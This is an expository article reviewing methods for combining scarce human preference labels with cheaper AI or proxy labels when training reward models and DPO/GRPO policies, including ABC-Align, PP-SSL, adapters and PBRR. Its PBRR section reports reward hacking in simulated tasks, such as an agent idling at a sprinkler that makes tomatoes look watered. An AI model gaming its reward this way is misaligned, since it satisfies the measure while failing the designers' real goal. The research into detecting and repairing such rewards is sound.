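Here, training with the corrected AI labels matched training on four times as many human labels, while mixing AI labels with the human ones brought little or no benefit over the human labels alone. Correction made almost no difference to PickScore on a second dataset, where the AI judge agreed with people on 93% of pairs, compared with 83% on the first. The researchers had also used PickScore to select the training pairs, but the corrected version kept its advantage on an unfiltered sample.

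Human raters partly confirmed the result. About 20 raters compared roughly 800 pairs of images without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected model to the mixed one 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall. They also preferred it 53.4% of the time for following the prompt, but this was not statistically significant. Overall, they slightly preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected model.

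The paper also expresses the correction as a change to the labels. Pairs without a human label keep the AI's label. If a quarter of the pairs have human labels and the AI wrongly chose the second image, the target for "first image preferred" becomes 4 instead of 1. If it wrongly chose the first, the target becomes −3 instead of 0. These exaggerated targets make up for similar errors in the pairs that nobody has checked. In practice, the researchers filled half of each batch with human-labelled pairs, which reduced the targets to 2 and −1.

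One result suggests that this extra weight on human labels explains part of the improvement. When the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-VL with CLIP, an older image model that agreed with people only 50% of the time, the corrected score changed little. Labels at chance level should add almost no information about human preferences, even after correction.

The correction helped least when the image model labelled its own training data, raising PickScore from 21.79 to 21.84. The model had been trained on the same human labels used to measure its errors, so few of its errors showed up on those pairs. A developer who fine-tunes an AI judge on human comparisons should therefore hold some out to measure its bias.

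## Adjusting the weight on human labels during training in ABC-Align

Residual correction leaves the noise from the small human sample in the result, no matter how many proxy labels a developer adds. Frankel and colleagues designed ABC-Align (adaptive bias control) to reduce that noise by letting some bias back in when doing so lowers the total error. The method adjusts the amount of bias at every training step.

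### The floor under unbiased correction

Training changes a model in small steps. Each step uses a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in every parameter that would reduce the loss fastest. A batch of human labels gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient that unlimited human labels would give. Frankel and colleagues prove that no unbiased correction of this kind can push the variance of the estimate below S/n, where

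S = σ² − C²/σ_f²

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient from one human label, σ_f² is the variance of the gradient from one proxy label, and C is the covariance between the two gradients on the same pair of answers. S is the part of σ² that the proxy's gradient can't predict. It is zero if the proxy matches every human label and equals σ² if the proxy's choices are unrelated to people's. Extra proxy labels do not change S, because they don't show where people and the proxy differ.

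S is easy to calculate in the long-answer example because the only parameter is the gap between the two scores. The gradient is then the model's predicted probability minus the label, so the variances are those of the labels. Suppose a developer has 50 human labels, people choose the long answer 40% of the time, and the proxy chooses it whenever a person does and sometimes when a person doesn't. Human labels alone give a typical error of 6.9 percentage points. If the proxy chooses the long answer 70% of the time, S is 0.171, and adding unlimited proxy labels reduces the error only to 5.9 points, the same as using 70 human labels alone. If the proxy chooses it 42% of the time, S is 0.019 and the error falls to 2.0 points, the same as using 630 human labels alone.

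### When a judge can at most double the data

Frankel and colleagues cite a related limit from model evaluation, where the aim is to estimate how often a model's answers are good. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if a judge agrees with the ground truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good, no unbiased correction can cut the need for ground-truth labels by more than half.

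Their proof first shows that unlimited judge labels can multiply the value of the ground-truth labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth. In a model with one parameter this equals σ²/S, so the formula restates the variance floor as a number of labels. They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half under the condition above.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right on 900. In the best case for the correction, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Half its rejections are false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and each ground-truth label is worth 1.8 labels used without the correction. This multiplier approaches 2 only as both accuracies approach 100%.

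Measured savings were usually even smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chat answers. The multiplier exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped a little. The limit also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

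The condition about the judged model's accuracy has no direct counterpart in preference training, but the formula still gives a rough estimate. If people's choices are split evenly between the two answers and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time makes each human label worth about 1.6 labels. The recent judges that matched people on 66% to 67% of data analyses would make each label worth only about 1.1, and doubling a label's value would require about 85% agreement.

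### PP-SSL and its single weight

The closest earlier method is PP-SSL, which *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) introduced for training classifiers and regression models. It applies the PPI++ correction to the gradient at each step, combining the gradient from human labels with the proxy's gradients on the large sample and on the human-labelled sample.

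The best λ, the weight on the correction, depends on how noisy the human labels are and how accurate the proxy is, and developers rarely know either. Earlier methods fixed λ or a schedule for it in advance. PP-SSL instead adjusts λ after every step to make the combined gradient shorter. This works because the average gradient is the same for every λ, so any extra squared length must come from noise.

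Shoham and colleagues were particularly concerned about minority groups on which the proxy does badly. They report that PP-SSL beat both uncorrected training and corrections with a preset λ when the data contained such a group. PP-SSL is still subject to the S/n floor.

### Three gradients and two weights

ABC-Align uses the same three gradients but no longer insists that the human one has a weight of 1:

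ABC gradient = a × (human gradient) + b × (proxy gradient on the large sample) + (1 − a − b) × (proxy gradient on the human-labelled sample)

Most of the methods covered so far correspond to particular choices of a and b.

| Method | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy labels only | 0 | 1 |
| Plain pooling | n/(n + N) | N/(n + N) |
| Full residual correction | 1 | 1 |
| PP-SSL | 1 | tuned |
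| ABC-Align | tuned | tuned |

The bias of the ABC gradient depends only on a. Both proxy gradients have the same average, because the two samples contain the same kinds of pairs. Their combined weight is always 1 − a, so changing b only shifts weight between them. The bias is therefore (1 − a) × B, where B is the size of the gap between the average proxy gradient and the average human gradient.

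With unlimited proxy labels and the best b for each a, the expected squared error is

(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a* = B² / (B² + S/n)

This amounts to a weighted average of the best unbiased correction, with weight a*, and the raw proxy, with weight 1 − a*. The formula has the same form as the one for the best weight in plain averaging, except that S replaces the full variance of a human label, because the proxy already explains some of that variance.

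The table applies it to the 50 human labels. Errors are in percentage points and assume unlimited proxy labels.

| | Proxy at 70% | Proxy at 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Error with human labels only | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Error with proxy labels only | 30 | 2.0 |
| Error with the best unbiased correction | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Best a | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Error with the best a and b | 5.7 | 1.4 |

Both proxies contribute about one point of bias. This hardly matters for the 70% proxy, where the method is nearly the same as PP-SSL. The method helps with the 42% proxy because the corrected estimate and the raw proxy are about equally good, so averaging them roughly halves the squared error.

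The minimum squared error is a* × S/n, so a* is also the fraction of the unbiased method's squared error that remains. With 1,000 human labels instead of 50, a* for the 42% proxy rises to 0.95, and accepting bias removes only 5% of the squared error. ABC-Align therefore helps most when human labels are very scarce and the proxy is already good.

### Estimating the weights during training

The formula for a* requires B and S, which the developer doesn't know. For reward models and DPO, ABC-Align instead learns a and b during training. It starts with human labels only (a = 1, b = 0) and, after each step, adjusts both weights in the direction that would have reduced the error.

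PP-SSL's measure of error no longer works once a can change. A biased gradient may be shorter because the bias cancels part of the true gradient, and rewarding this would push the weights towards the proxy for the wrong reason. Frankel and colleagues therefore minimise

(squared length of the ABC gradient) − 2(1 − a) × H

where H measures how far the bias and the true gradient point the same way. To estimate H, they split the human-labelled batch in two and use one half for the true gradient and the other for the bias. Using the same labels for both would let a chance error in one look like a real relationship with the other.

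Each step processes the human-labelled pairs twice, once with each kind of label, which adds a modest amount of computation. With the DPO experiment's batches of 8 human and 32 proxy comparisons, that is 48 passes instead of 40. The theory guarantees that the average error per step approaches that of the best fixed pair of weights as training goes on. In practice, the researchers smoothed the estimates of H over time, which made the estimates steadier but weakened the guarantee.

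A harder problem is that 50 labels provide little information about a small bias. The 42% proxy disagrees with people on only 2% of pairs, an average of one in 50. More than a third of samples of 50 pairs would contain no disagreement, and a developer with such a sample could not tell this proxy from a perfect one. The theory assumes that every step draws new human labels, but a real run reuses the same small set, and repeated passes cannot reveal a bias that doesn't appear in it.

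The method also balances bias against the noise of a single step, although noise partly averages out over many steps and bias does not. In the formula, n is the number of human labels in the batch. The reward-model experiments used batches of 16, for which a* with the 42% proxy is only 0.25. If n were instead the roughly 3,900 human labels in one of those runs, a* would be 0.99. The figures would differ for a model with thousands of parameters, but tuning the weight at each step seems likely to give the proxy more weight than the full dataset justifies.

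Frankel and colleagues recognise that this leaves a lasting bias and propose a variant to remove it. The variant keeps a running average of the gap between the proxy and human gradients and subtracts the corresponding share from each update. They prove that the remaining bias shrinks towards zero under suitable step sizes, but report no experiments with the variant.

### Tests with simulated proxies

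The first experiment trained a linear reward model on synthetic data with 20 features, 50 ground-truth comparisons and 5,000 proxy comparisons. Frankel and colleagues biased the proxy by adding an error vector of fixed length, between 0 and 1, to the true feature weights. When the error was 0.4 or less, ABC-Align nearly matched training on proxy labels alone and beat PP-SSL. As the error grew, the method gave more weight to the ground truth and its accuracy declined gradually. Most of ABC-Align's advantage came from pairs with nearly equal scores.

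Even the worst proxy in this test was quite good. The true weights have a typical length of about 4.5, so an error of length 1 changes their direction by at most about 13 degrees, and the proxy would order only about 7% of pairs incorrectly. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about judges that disagree with people on a third of pairs.

The reward-model experiments used Skywork-Reward-80K, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. Frankel and colleagues kept the original labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the training pairs and created proxy labels by randomly flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the remaining labels. They froze Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained only a scoring layer on top of it. In the hardest setting, with 1% original labels and 20% flips, ABC-Align ranked 77% of test pairs correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the original labels alone. ABC-Align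 outperformed plain pooling and PP-SSL by 3 to 7 percentage points in every setting.

ABC-Align also did better on separate benchmarks, with 5% original labels and 10% flips. On the human-preference part of PPE, a test for reward models, it scored 65.0%, compared with 62.3% for PP-SSL, 59.8% for plain pooling and 56.9% for the original labels alone.

Random flips are the easier kind of error here because they preserve the ranking, which is all the tests measure. By the earlier calculation for noisy labels, 77,000 labels with 20% flips are as informative as roughly 27,000 clean ones for estimating a preference rate, so plain pooling should have done well. It may have fallen short partly because every method used the same base step size, which may have suited some better than others.

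Frankel and colleagues also compared the tuned weights with fixed ones. They tried mixtures in which a and b added up to 1, which removes the proxy gradient on the human-labelled sample and leaves an ordinary hand-set weighting of the two sources. The best mixture put about 80% of the weight on the proxy and reached 69%. ABC-Align's automatic tuning reached 68% without a search, and PP-SSL reached 67% with its best fixed λ and 64% with its own tuning. With random flips, a well-chosen constant did as well as the adaptive method, but finding it takes several training runs and some held-out ground-truth labels.

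These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. The test used five times as many original labels and half as many flips as the hardest setting, yet ABC-Align scored 68% instead of 77%. The paper does not explain the difference.

### DPO and GRPO

For DPO, the researchers trained all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, again flipping labels at random, this time 10% of the proxy labels. The table shows how often the policy's implied reward was higher for the preferred answer on held-out pairs.

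| Training | 5% original labels | 30% original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels only | 64% | 68% |
| Plain pooling | 67% | 70% |
| PP-SSL | 69% | 72% |
| ABC-Align | 72% | 75% |

ABC-Align with about 2,900 original labels beat training on 17,400 original labels alone. But nobody compared the trained models' answers, so it is unclear whether users would notice a 3-point gain over PP-SSL.

The last experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The prompts were grade-school maths problems. An automatic check of the final answer provided the ground truth for some, and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of test problems when 5% of the training prompts had ground truth and 75.2% when 30% did.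 PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points behind.

The model's answers keep changing in GRPO, so the best weights change too. ABC-Align therefore re-estimates B, S and the other quantities from each batch and puts them directly into the formula for a*. It also standardises the two sources' rewards separately before combining their gradients, because otherwise the scale of one source's scores could affect the weight of the other. The results suggest that the method extends beyond preference comparisons, but they provide no evidence about human preferences.

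### Real proxies

Only one experiment on language-model data used proxies with natural biases. In it, Frankel and colleagues replaced the random flips with labels from three small reward models and one untrained score layer. They report that the main proxy's disagreements clustered around style, such as length and formatting. All the runs used 5% original labels from Skywork-Reward-80K.

| Proxy | Agreement with original labels | Original labels only | Plain pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
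|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained score layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

As expected, plain pooling helps with the two better proxies, hurts slightly at 66% agreement, and loses 11 points when the proxy is at chance. PP-SSL, also as expected, matches the result from the original labels alone when the proxy is uninformative.

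ABC-Align gained five points even with a chance-level proxy. This is surprising because Frankel and colleagues say that the method shifts back towards the original labels as the proxy gets worse, which would give about 66%. The paper does not explain the gain. The useless labels may have acted as regularisation. The score layer has about 3,000 parameters and only about 3,900 original labels to fit them, so shrinking the noisy estimates may have helped, as in Stein's paradox. PP-SSL could not benefit in this way because it keeps a at 1. If this is right, an ordinary penalty on large parameters might have produced the same gain without a proxy, but the experiments include no such baseline.

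It is also odd that ABC-Align did best with the proxy that agreed with 74% of the original labels rather than the one that agreed with 82%. The paper does not explain this either. A less accurate proxy can in principle be more useful, because S depends on how the gradients vary together and not directly on agreement, but PP-SSL also depends on S and did slightly worse with the 74% proxy. With 2,000 test pairs, each score has a margin of about two points either way, so the order of the top two could be due to chance. A five-point gain is too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs alone, but different training runs could vary by more than that, and the table gives neither error bars nor the number of runs.

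### Who supplied the "human" labels

Frankel and colleagues describe the original labels in both the Skywork and UltraFeedback experiments as human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from a model's ratings. The DPO experiment therefore compared AI labels with randomly altered copies of those labels.

Most of the Skywork labels probably don't come from people either. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a collection built entirely from public preference datasets. One of them, OffsetBias, contributes more than 8,000 pairs designed to counter shortcuts such as preferring the longer answer. HelpSteer2, whose ratings come from people, supplies 7,221 pairs according to *RM-R1* (2025), or about 9% of the total.

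*RM-R1* also finds that in roughly 30% of the collection, mostly mathematics and code, the rejected answer always contains a stray formatting marker and the accepted one never does. A reward model could therefore choose correctly by detecting the marker, without learning anything about quality. Frankel and colleagues do not mention removing these pairs. Every method could use this shortcut, but some may have learned it faster than others, so part of the difference in accuracy may be unrelated to preferences.

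Disagreement among real people would also raise S, which strengthens the case for relying on the proxy. But the same disagreement would make the proxy's bias harder to measure, and ABC-Align needs that measurement to set how much it relies on the proxy.

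## Learning the proxy first and a small correction second

ABC-Align and the methods before it train a single model on both kinds of label at once. A developer can instead train a model of the proxy's preferences on the proxy labels, then use the human labels only to learn a correction for how people differ from the proxy. The proxy labels can't outweigh the human ones, because only the human labels shape the correction. The developer also doesn't need pairs labelled by both people and the proxy, since the first model can predict the proxy's choice on any pair.

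Whether this saves human labels depends on how simple the correction is. In the long-answer example, the reward gap is 0.85 for the proxy and −0.41 for people, so the correction is about −1.25. For a single pair like this, estimating the correction takes as many human labels as estimating people's preference directly, so the developer gains nothing.

Suppose there are 1,000 topics with one human label each. The proxy's gap varies from topic to topic, but people always rate the long answer 1.25 lower than the proxy does. All 1,000 labels then help estimate that one number. Where people choose the long answer about 40% of the time, the corrected rate is typically off by only 1.5 percentage points. If the correction took a different value in each of 100 groups of topics, each value would be estimated from ten labels, and the typical error would be about 15 percentage points.

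### Student doctors and an experienced doctor

Zhu and colleagues give theoretical conditions under which the correction is simple enough. In their medical example, pooling would produce a policy close to the student doctors', but the students' prescriptions still contain useful information.

Two graduate students in their twenties complain of morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of a tumour and orders a blood test. A 40-year-old teacher has a fever, nausea and back pain. The student doctor recommends rest, a healthy diet and exercise, while the experienced doctor orders an ECG to check the heart.

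The student doctor is wrong about all three patients, but puts the two with headaches in one group and the teacher in another, as the experienced doctor does. The experienced doctor therefore only has to supply a better treatment for each group. If the students' records contain 10,000 descriptions of 50 complaints, the expert labels need to cover only the 50 complaints.

### Four conditions on the proxy

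Let π_P(x) be the proxy's probabilities for the possible responses to a prompt x, and π_E(x) the expert's. Both sources must group prompts alike, so that whenever one of them responds to two prompts identically, the other does too:

π_E(x₁) = π_E(x₂) if and only if π_P(x₁) = π_P(x₂)

Student doctors can meet this condition if their training has taught them which details of a complaint matter, even when they choose the wrong treatment. Crowd workers with no medical background would probably not meet it.

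The headache example nearly fails. A morning headache is suspicious because of its timing, so the students have to treat it differently from an afternoon headache even though they blame stress for both. If they prescribe the same painkillers in the same proportions for both, no correction based on their prescriptions can tell the two patients apart. A needless distinction between two patients is less serious. The correction can assign both to the same treatment, so the proof still holds.

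The proxy must also be able to express every expert response, though not necessarily to the right prompt:

{π_E(x) for every prompt x} ⊆ {π_P(x) for every prompt x}

A student who knows all the treatments but gives them to the wrong patients meets this condition, while one who has never heard of an ECG fails it. A student who always hedges also fails, because the condition applies to the whole set of probabilities given to the treatments. If the expert orders an ECG 95% of the time for some kinds of patient and the student never does so more than 70% of the time for any kind of patient, the student can't express the expert's response.

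A further condition limits how varied the responses are. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, it takes about 10⁴⁷⁰ numbers to specify an arbitrary set of response probabilities. The proxy's actual responses must need only D numbers, where D is small. Formally, there must be a one-to-one function φ that turns each point v in a bounded D-dimensional region into a set of response probabilities, covers everything the proxy does, and roughly preserves distances:

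‖v₁ − v₂‖ / L₁ ≤ d(φ(v₁), φ(v₂)) ≤ L₂ × ‖v₁ − v₂‖

L₁ and L₂ are constants, and d measures the distance between two sets of probabilities as τ times the largest difference in log-probability for any response. Student doctors whose advice varies mainly in urgency, suspected organ and dose could plausibly meet this condition. A proxy that answers questions on every subject, with a different kind of answer for each, would fail it for any small D.

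Finally, similar proxy responses must correspond to similar expert responses:

d(π_E(x₁), π_E(x₂)) ≤ L × d(π_P(x₁), π_P(x₂))

Students meet this condition if they start from the wrong dose but adjust it much as the expert does when a patient improves. Zhu and colleagues do not expect it to hold for crowdsourced raters or for raters who deliberately mislead.

This last condition is probably the hardest for a language model to meet. A model rarely gives exactly the same probabilities for two prompts, so it might recommend a blood test slightly more often for morning headaches than for afternoon ones. That small difference technically separates the two groups, but the expert treats them very differently, so L has to be enormous. The number of expert labels needed in the theory grows quickly with L.

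Whether a correction can fix an AI judge's length bias depends on the form the bias takes. Suppose people want detail on technical questions and brevity on casual ones. If the judge adds a fixed bonus for length to an otherwise sound opinion, its preferences still differ between the two kinds of question, and a correction can recover what people want. If it always picks the longer answer, its choices don't show which questions call for brevity.

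### Fitting the proxy, then the adapter

In the first stage, the developer trains a model with three parts on the proxy comparisons, using the DPO loss:

proxy policy: prompt → encoder → linear layer → decoder → response

The encoder turns the prompt into D + 1 nonnegative weights that sum to one. The linear layer uses these weights to average D + 1 fixed corner points into a point in the D-dimensional region, and the decoder turns that point into probabilities for the responses.

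In the second stage, the developer freezes all three parts and inserts an adapter, which turns one set of weights into another:

expert policy: prompt → encoder → adapter → linear layer → decoder → response

Only the adapter learns from the expert comparisons, again with the DPO loss. Suppose the encoder gives a morning headache a weight of 0.8 on the corner for painkillers and 0.2 on the corner for blood tests. The adapter might learn to swap these weights, and the swap would apply to every patient with that complaint, however they described it.

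Zhu and colleagues prove that such an adapter always exists under the four conditions. The decoder can produce every expert response, the proxy's response to a prompt determines the expert's, and small changes in one lead to limited changes in the other. The result holds for any encoder, linear layer and decoder that together reproduce the proxy's policy, so the developer doesn't need to find a particular set.

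In a language model, each new word of an answer can normally draw on every word of the prompt, but in this design the answer can depend on the prompt only through D + 1 numbers. That may be reasonable for choosing a treatment, but it would severely restrict a general chat assistant.

### Why the number of expert labels depends on D

The adapter is a function from one small space to another. One can learn an unknown smooth function by dividing its input space into cells small enough that the output barely changes within each, then collecting examples in every cell. With ten divisions per dimension, a two-dimensional space has 100 cells and a three-dimensional space has 1,000.

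Without the proxy, the learner has to start from a general-purpose numerical description of the prompt whose dimension D′ is much larger than D. With D′ = 100, the same division gives 10¹⁰⁰ cells. The proxy data shrink the problem by showing which few features of a prompt affect the response.

Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the number of expert labels that suffices is proportional to

(D / ε²) × (c√D / ε)ᴰ

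Here ε is the acceptable error in the average loss, and c grows with how sharply the responses can change. Without proxy data, D′ replaces D and the constant is different. Since the number of dimensions, D, is also the exponent, reducing it has a far greater effect than a modest change in the other quantities.

The formula is no guide to how many labels to buy. If the constants that measure sharpness all equal 1 and ε is 0.1, it gives about 660,000 expert labels for D = 1 and 2.7 billion for D = 2, including the logarithmic factor. The results with and without proxy data are both upper bounds, so comparing them does not prove that a learner without proxy data needs more expert labels. A pretrained language model groups similar prompts before any preference training, and developers routinely fine-tune such models on thousands of comparisons rather than 10¹⁰⁰.

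The most important assumption is that the first stage recovers the shared parts exactly. Zhu and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation when the proxy dataset is much larger than the expert one, but their bound has no term for any remaining error. Such errors would matter most for responses that the proxy rarely gives. If student doctors order a blood test for one patient in 500, then 100,000 proxy comparisons, each about a different patient, include only about 200 such cases. The experienced doctor may order the test often, but more expert labels could not correct any errors in the decoder, because it is frozen.

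The December 2024 preprint contains no experiments and describes an empirical evaluation as ongoing work. The abstract that Zhu and colleagues published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025 mentions no experiments either. Their ICML slides add a small synthetic example with prompts of five random numbers, three possible responses and D = 1. The proxy's log-probabilities are the expert's divided by 5, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the expert gives the three responses 80%, 15% and 5%, the proxy gives them 44%, 31% and 25%. The text of the slides reports no scores. This proxy only flattens the expert's probabilities and never reverses a preference, so even a large reduction in the expert data needed would be weak evidence about biased judges.

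For now, the conditions are more useful for choosing proxy raters than for training a model. Under these conditions, medical students are better proxy raters than crowd workers, even if both groups make the same number of mistakes, because the students' mistakes are easier to correct. A developer could also check the grouping condition by finding pairs of prompts that the proxy treats alike and asking an expert whether both prompts in each pair deserve the same response. An adapter cannot help with the pairs for which the expert says no.

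### Repairing a hand-written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested a related idea on simulated control tasks rather than language models. Its proxy is a hand-written reward function, such as "maximise the average speed of traffic", rather than a set of comparisons. The developer already has the exact formula, so there is no N and no first stage that could go wrong.

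Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction g:

corrected reward = hand-written reward + g

The correction is a neural network that looks at one step of a run at a time, meaning the situation, the action and the situation that follows. It starts at zero, and the developer then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning on the corrected reward.
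2. Run this policy k times, and run a reference policy k times. The reference policy can be crude, for example one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask people which run is better for all k² pairs that contain one run from each policy.
4. Fit g again, using all the comparisons collected so far.

Fitting g by maximum likelihood alone would leave a choice open. If people prefer run B but the reward ranks run A higher, g can fix the ranking by raising B or by lowering A. PBRR adds two penalties that favour lowering A:

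loss = preference loss + λ₁ × (average g² for both runs, where the hand-written reward ranks the pair correctly) + λ₂ × (average g² for the preferred run, where it ranks the pair wrongly)

In this formula, g is the total correction over a run. For example, suppose the hand-written reward gives option A 10 points, option C 9 and the reference policy's option B 3, while people prefer C to B and B to A. The first policy chooses A, and people say that B is better than A. PBRR lowers A's score to below 3 and leaves the others alone, so the next policy chooses C after a single comparison. Raising B's score to above 10 would have fitted the comparison equally well, but the next policy would then have chosen B, like the reference policy, instead of C.

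The penalties suit hand-written rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual problem. The penalties weaken as PBRR collects more comparisons that agree with the hand-written reward, so g can eventually correct other errors too.

PBRR can also get stuck. Suppose people would like a fourth option even more than C, but the hand-written reward gives it 1 point. Once the policy chooses C, people prefer C to B and the reward already ranks C above B, so g does not change. The paper includes an example of this kind. For the version used in the experiments, it proves only that the final policy does at least as well as the reference policy, given unlimited noiseless comparisons. Another version explores more widely and has a stronger guarantee, but the researchers did not test it because its calculations are intractable in complex environments.

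### Tests on four simulated tasks

The four tasks come from earlier research on reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Result of maximising it | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
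| Giving insulin to a diabetes patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Low costs and poor health | 1,521 |
| Steering self-driving cars onto a highway | Average speed of all vehicles | The cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Tomatoes that look watered | The agent stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR was ahead of every alternative on three of the four tasks and tied with learning a reward from scratch on the traffic task. Two rounds took 722 comparisons for the traffic and tomato tasks but 12,482 for the pandemic task. Within the full budgets, no alternative beat PBRR on any task, and PBRR's policies outperformed the reference policy on all four. The paper plots these results as curves averaged over three training runs.

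The tomato task shows why the alternatives did worse. The agent should earn a reward only for its first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that learned from scratch still rewarded every visit, so its agent kept returning to the same tomato. Residual Reward Modeling, which also adds a learned correction to the hand-written reward, compared runs of the current policy with one another. These runs all headed for the sprinkler and differed mainly in how many tomatoes they passed on the way. The comparisons therefore raised the reward for those few tomatoes and gave no information about the rest of the grid.

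An additive correction is not enough by itself. Replacing PBRR's loss with the ordinary preference loss made performance less stable and reduced it on all four tasks. The other repair methods, when given PBRR's loss, still needed more comparisons than PBRR except on the traffic task. A randomly initialised reference policy worked almost as well as the original one, so the reference seems to help mainly by showing situations that the current policy avoids. PBRR also worked with a reward that wrongly penalised three of the nine tomatoes, though it needed more comparisons.

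The researchers simulated all the human preferences by sampling from the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so the simulated raters had no systematic bias and always had the same goal. At the 12 minutes per comparison that Mikhailov and colleagues recorded for chat answers, people would need about 1,250 hours to make the 6,241 comparisons in one round of the pandemic task. But those comparisons involve only 158 different runs, so asking people to rank the runs might take much less time. The researchers also tuned the networks' settings on comparisons that included runs from a policy trained on the true reward, which a developer would not have in practice.

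New policies trained on the repaired rewards generally performed well, but in the insulin task performance eventually declined when training continued for much longer than it had during the repair.

PBRR's correction is small in a different sense from the adapter, which is small because it takes only a few numbers as input. The network for g has up to five layers of 512 units and is about as large as a reward model learned from scratch, but the penalties keep its output near zero where the hand-written reward already works. g also takes the situation itself as input, not just the proxy's response, so it can learn distinctions the proxy misses. A developer could try the same approach on comparisons by freezing a reward model trained on AI labels and learning g from human ones, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this.

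## Pre-training on forum votes in WorldPM

The adapter and PBRR both hold the proxy's contribution fixed and learn a separate correction. A simpler approach is to train a reward model on proxy labels, then continue training the same model on human comparisons, with nothing held fixed. Forum votes suit the first stage, known as preference-model pre-training, because millions of them already exist. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 15 million pairs of replies from the Stack Exchange forums.

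### Why the order matters

In the long-answer example, training on proxy labels gives a reward model that prefers the long answer 70% of the time, a reward gap of 0.85. Ten thousand labels and ten million lead to the same place. Training on human comparisons then moves the gap a little at each step:

new gap = old gap − step size × (σ(old gap) − 0.4)

With a step size of 0.1, the rate for the long answer is 64% after 10 steps, drops below 50% at about step 46, and reaches 43% after 100 steps and 40% after 200. N does not appear in the formula, so the proxy labels can't outweigh the human ones by number. But a developer who stopped after 10 steps would still have a reward model that ranks the long answer first.

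The length of fine-tuning therefore controls how much the proxy influences the final model, as the weight does in a pooled loss. Stopping early can help when the proxy is good and the human labels are few, because the model keeps some of the more precise estimate it learned from the proxy.

Fine-tuning also mainly changes scores for the kinds of answer that the human comparisons cover. If forum users vote for jokes and the human comparisons contain none, fine-tuning would do little to lower the scores of jokes.

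Training on preference data does not simply overwrite what a model learned earlier. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models already differed in the same way. The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data, repeated this with different sources and amounts of data, and found the effect "surprisingly durable". These biases came from ordinary text rather than proxy labels.

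### Sequential DPO can add preferences together

With DPO, the result also depends on the reference model. Developers often train in stages and use the model from the end of one stage as the reference for the next, as *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) does. The second stage then fits the human preference as a change from the proxy-trained model, so the two reward gaps add up:

0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44

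At τ = 0.1, the final policy gives the long answer 98.8% of the time, even though the human labels came last and training ran to completion. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference in both stages, the human gap replaces the proxy gap, and the final policy gives the long answer 1.7% of the time.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, prove the general result that if every stage reaches its exact optimum and the reference model is updated each time, each data source adds a fixed amount to the log-odds between two answers, so the order of the sources makes no difference. They tested this with IPO on four small models and up to nine data sources, in three orders. Changing the order altered the models' preferences by at most twice as much as repeating a run with a new random seed.

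WorldPM is a Bradley–Terry reward model. The loss for such models has no reference, so later labels replace earlier preferences instead of adding to them.

### Preference-model pre-training in 2021

The method goes back to an early Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021). They trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters on 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comment threads and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages. In the Wikipedia pairs, the better passage was the one an editor had restored after suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned the models on smaller datasets, including human comparisons of summaries, a test of common sense and five sets of ethical questions.

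With 500 comparisons for fine-tuning, pre-training clearly improved accuracy in models above about one billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the larger models still benefited, but less.

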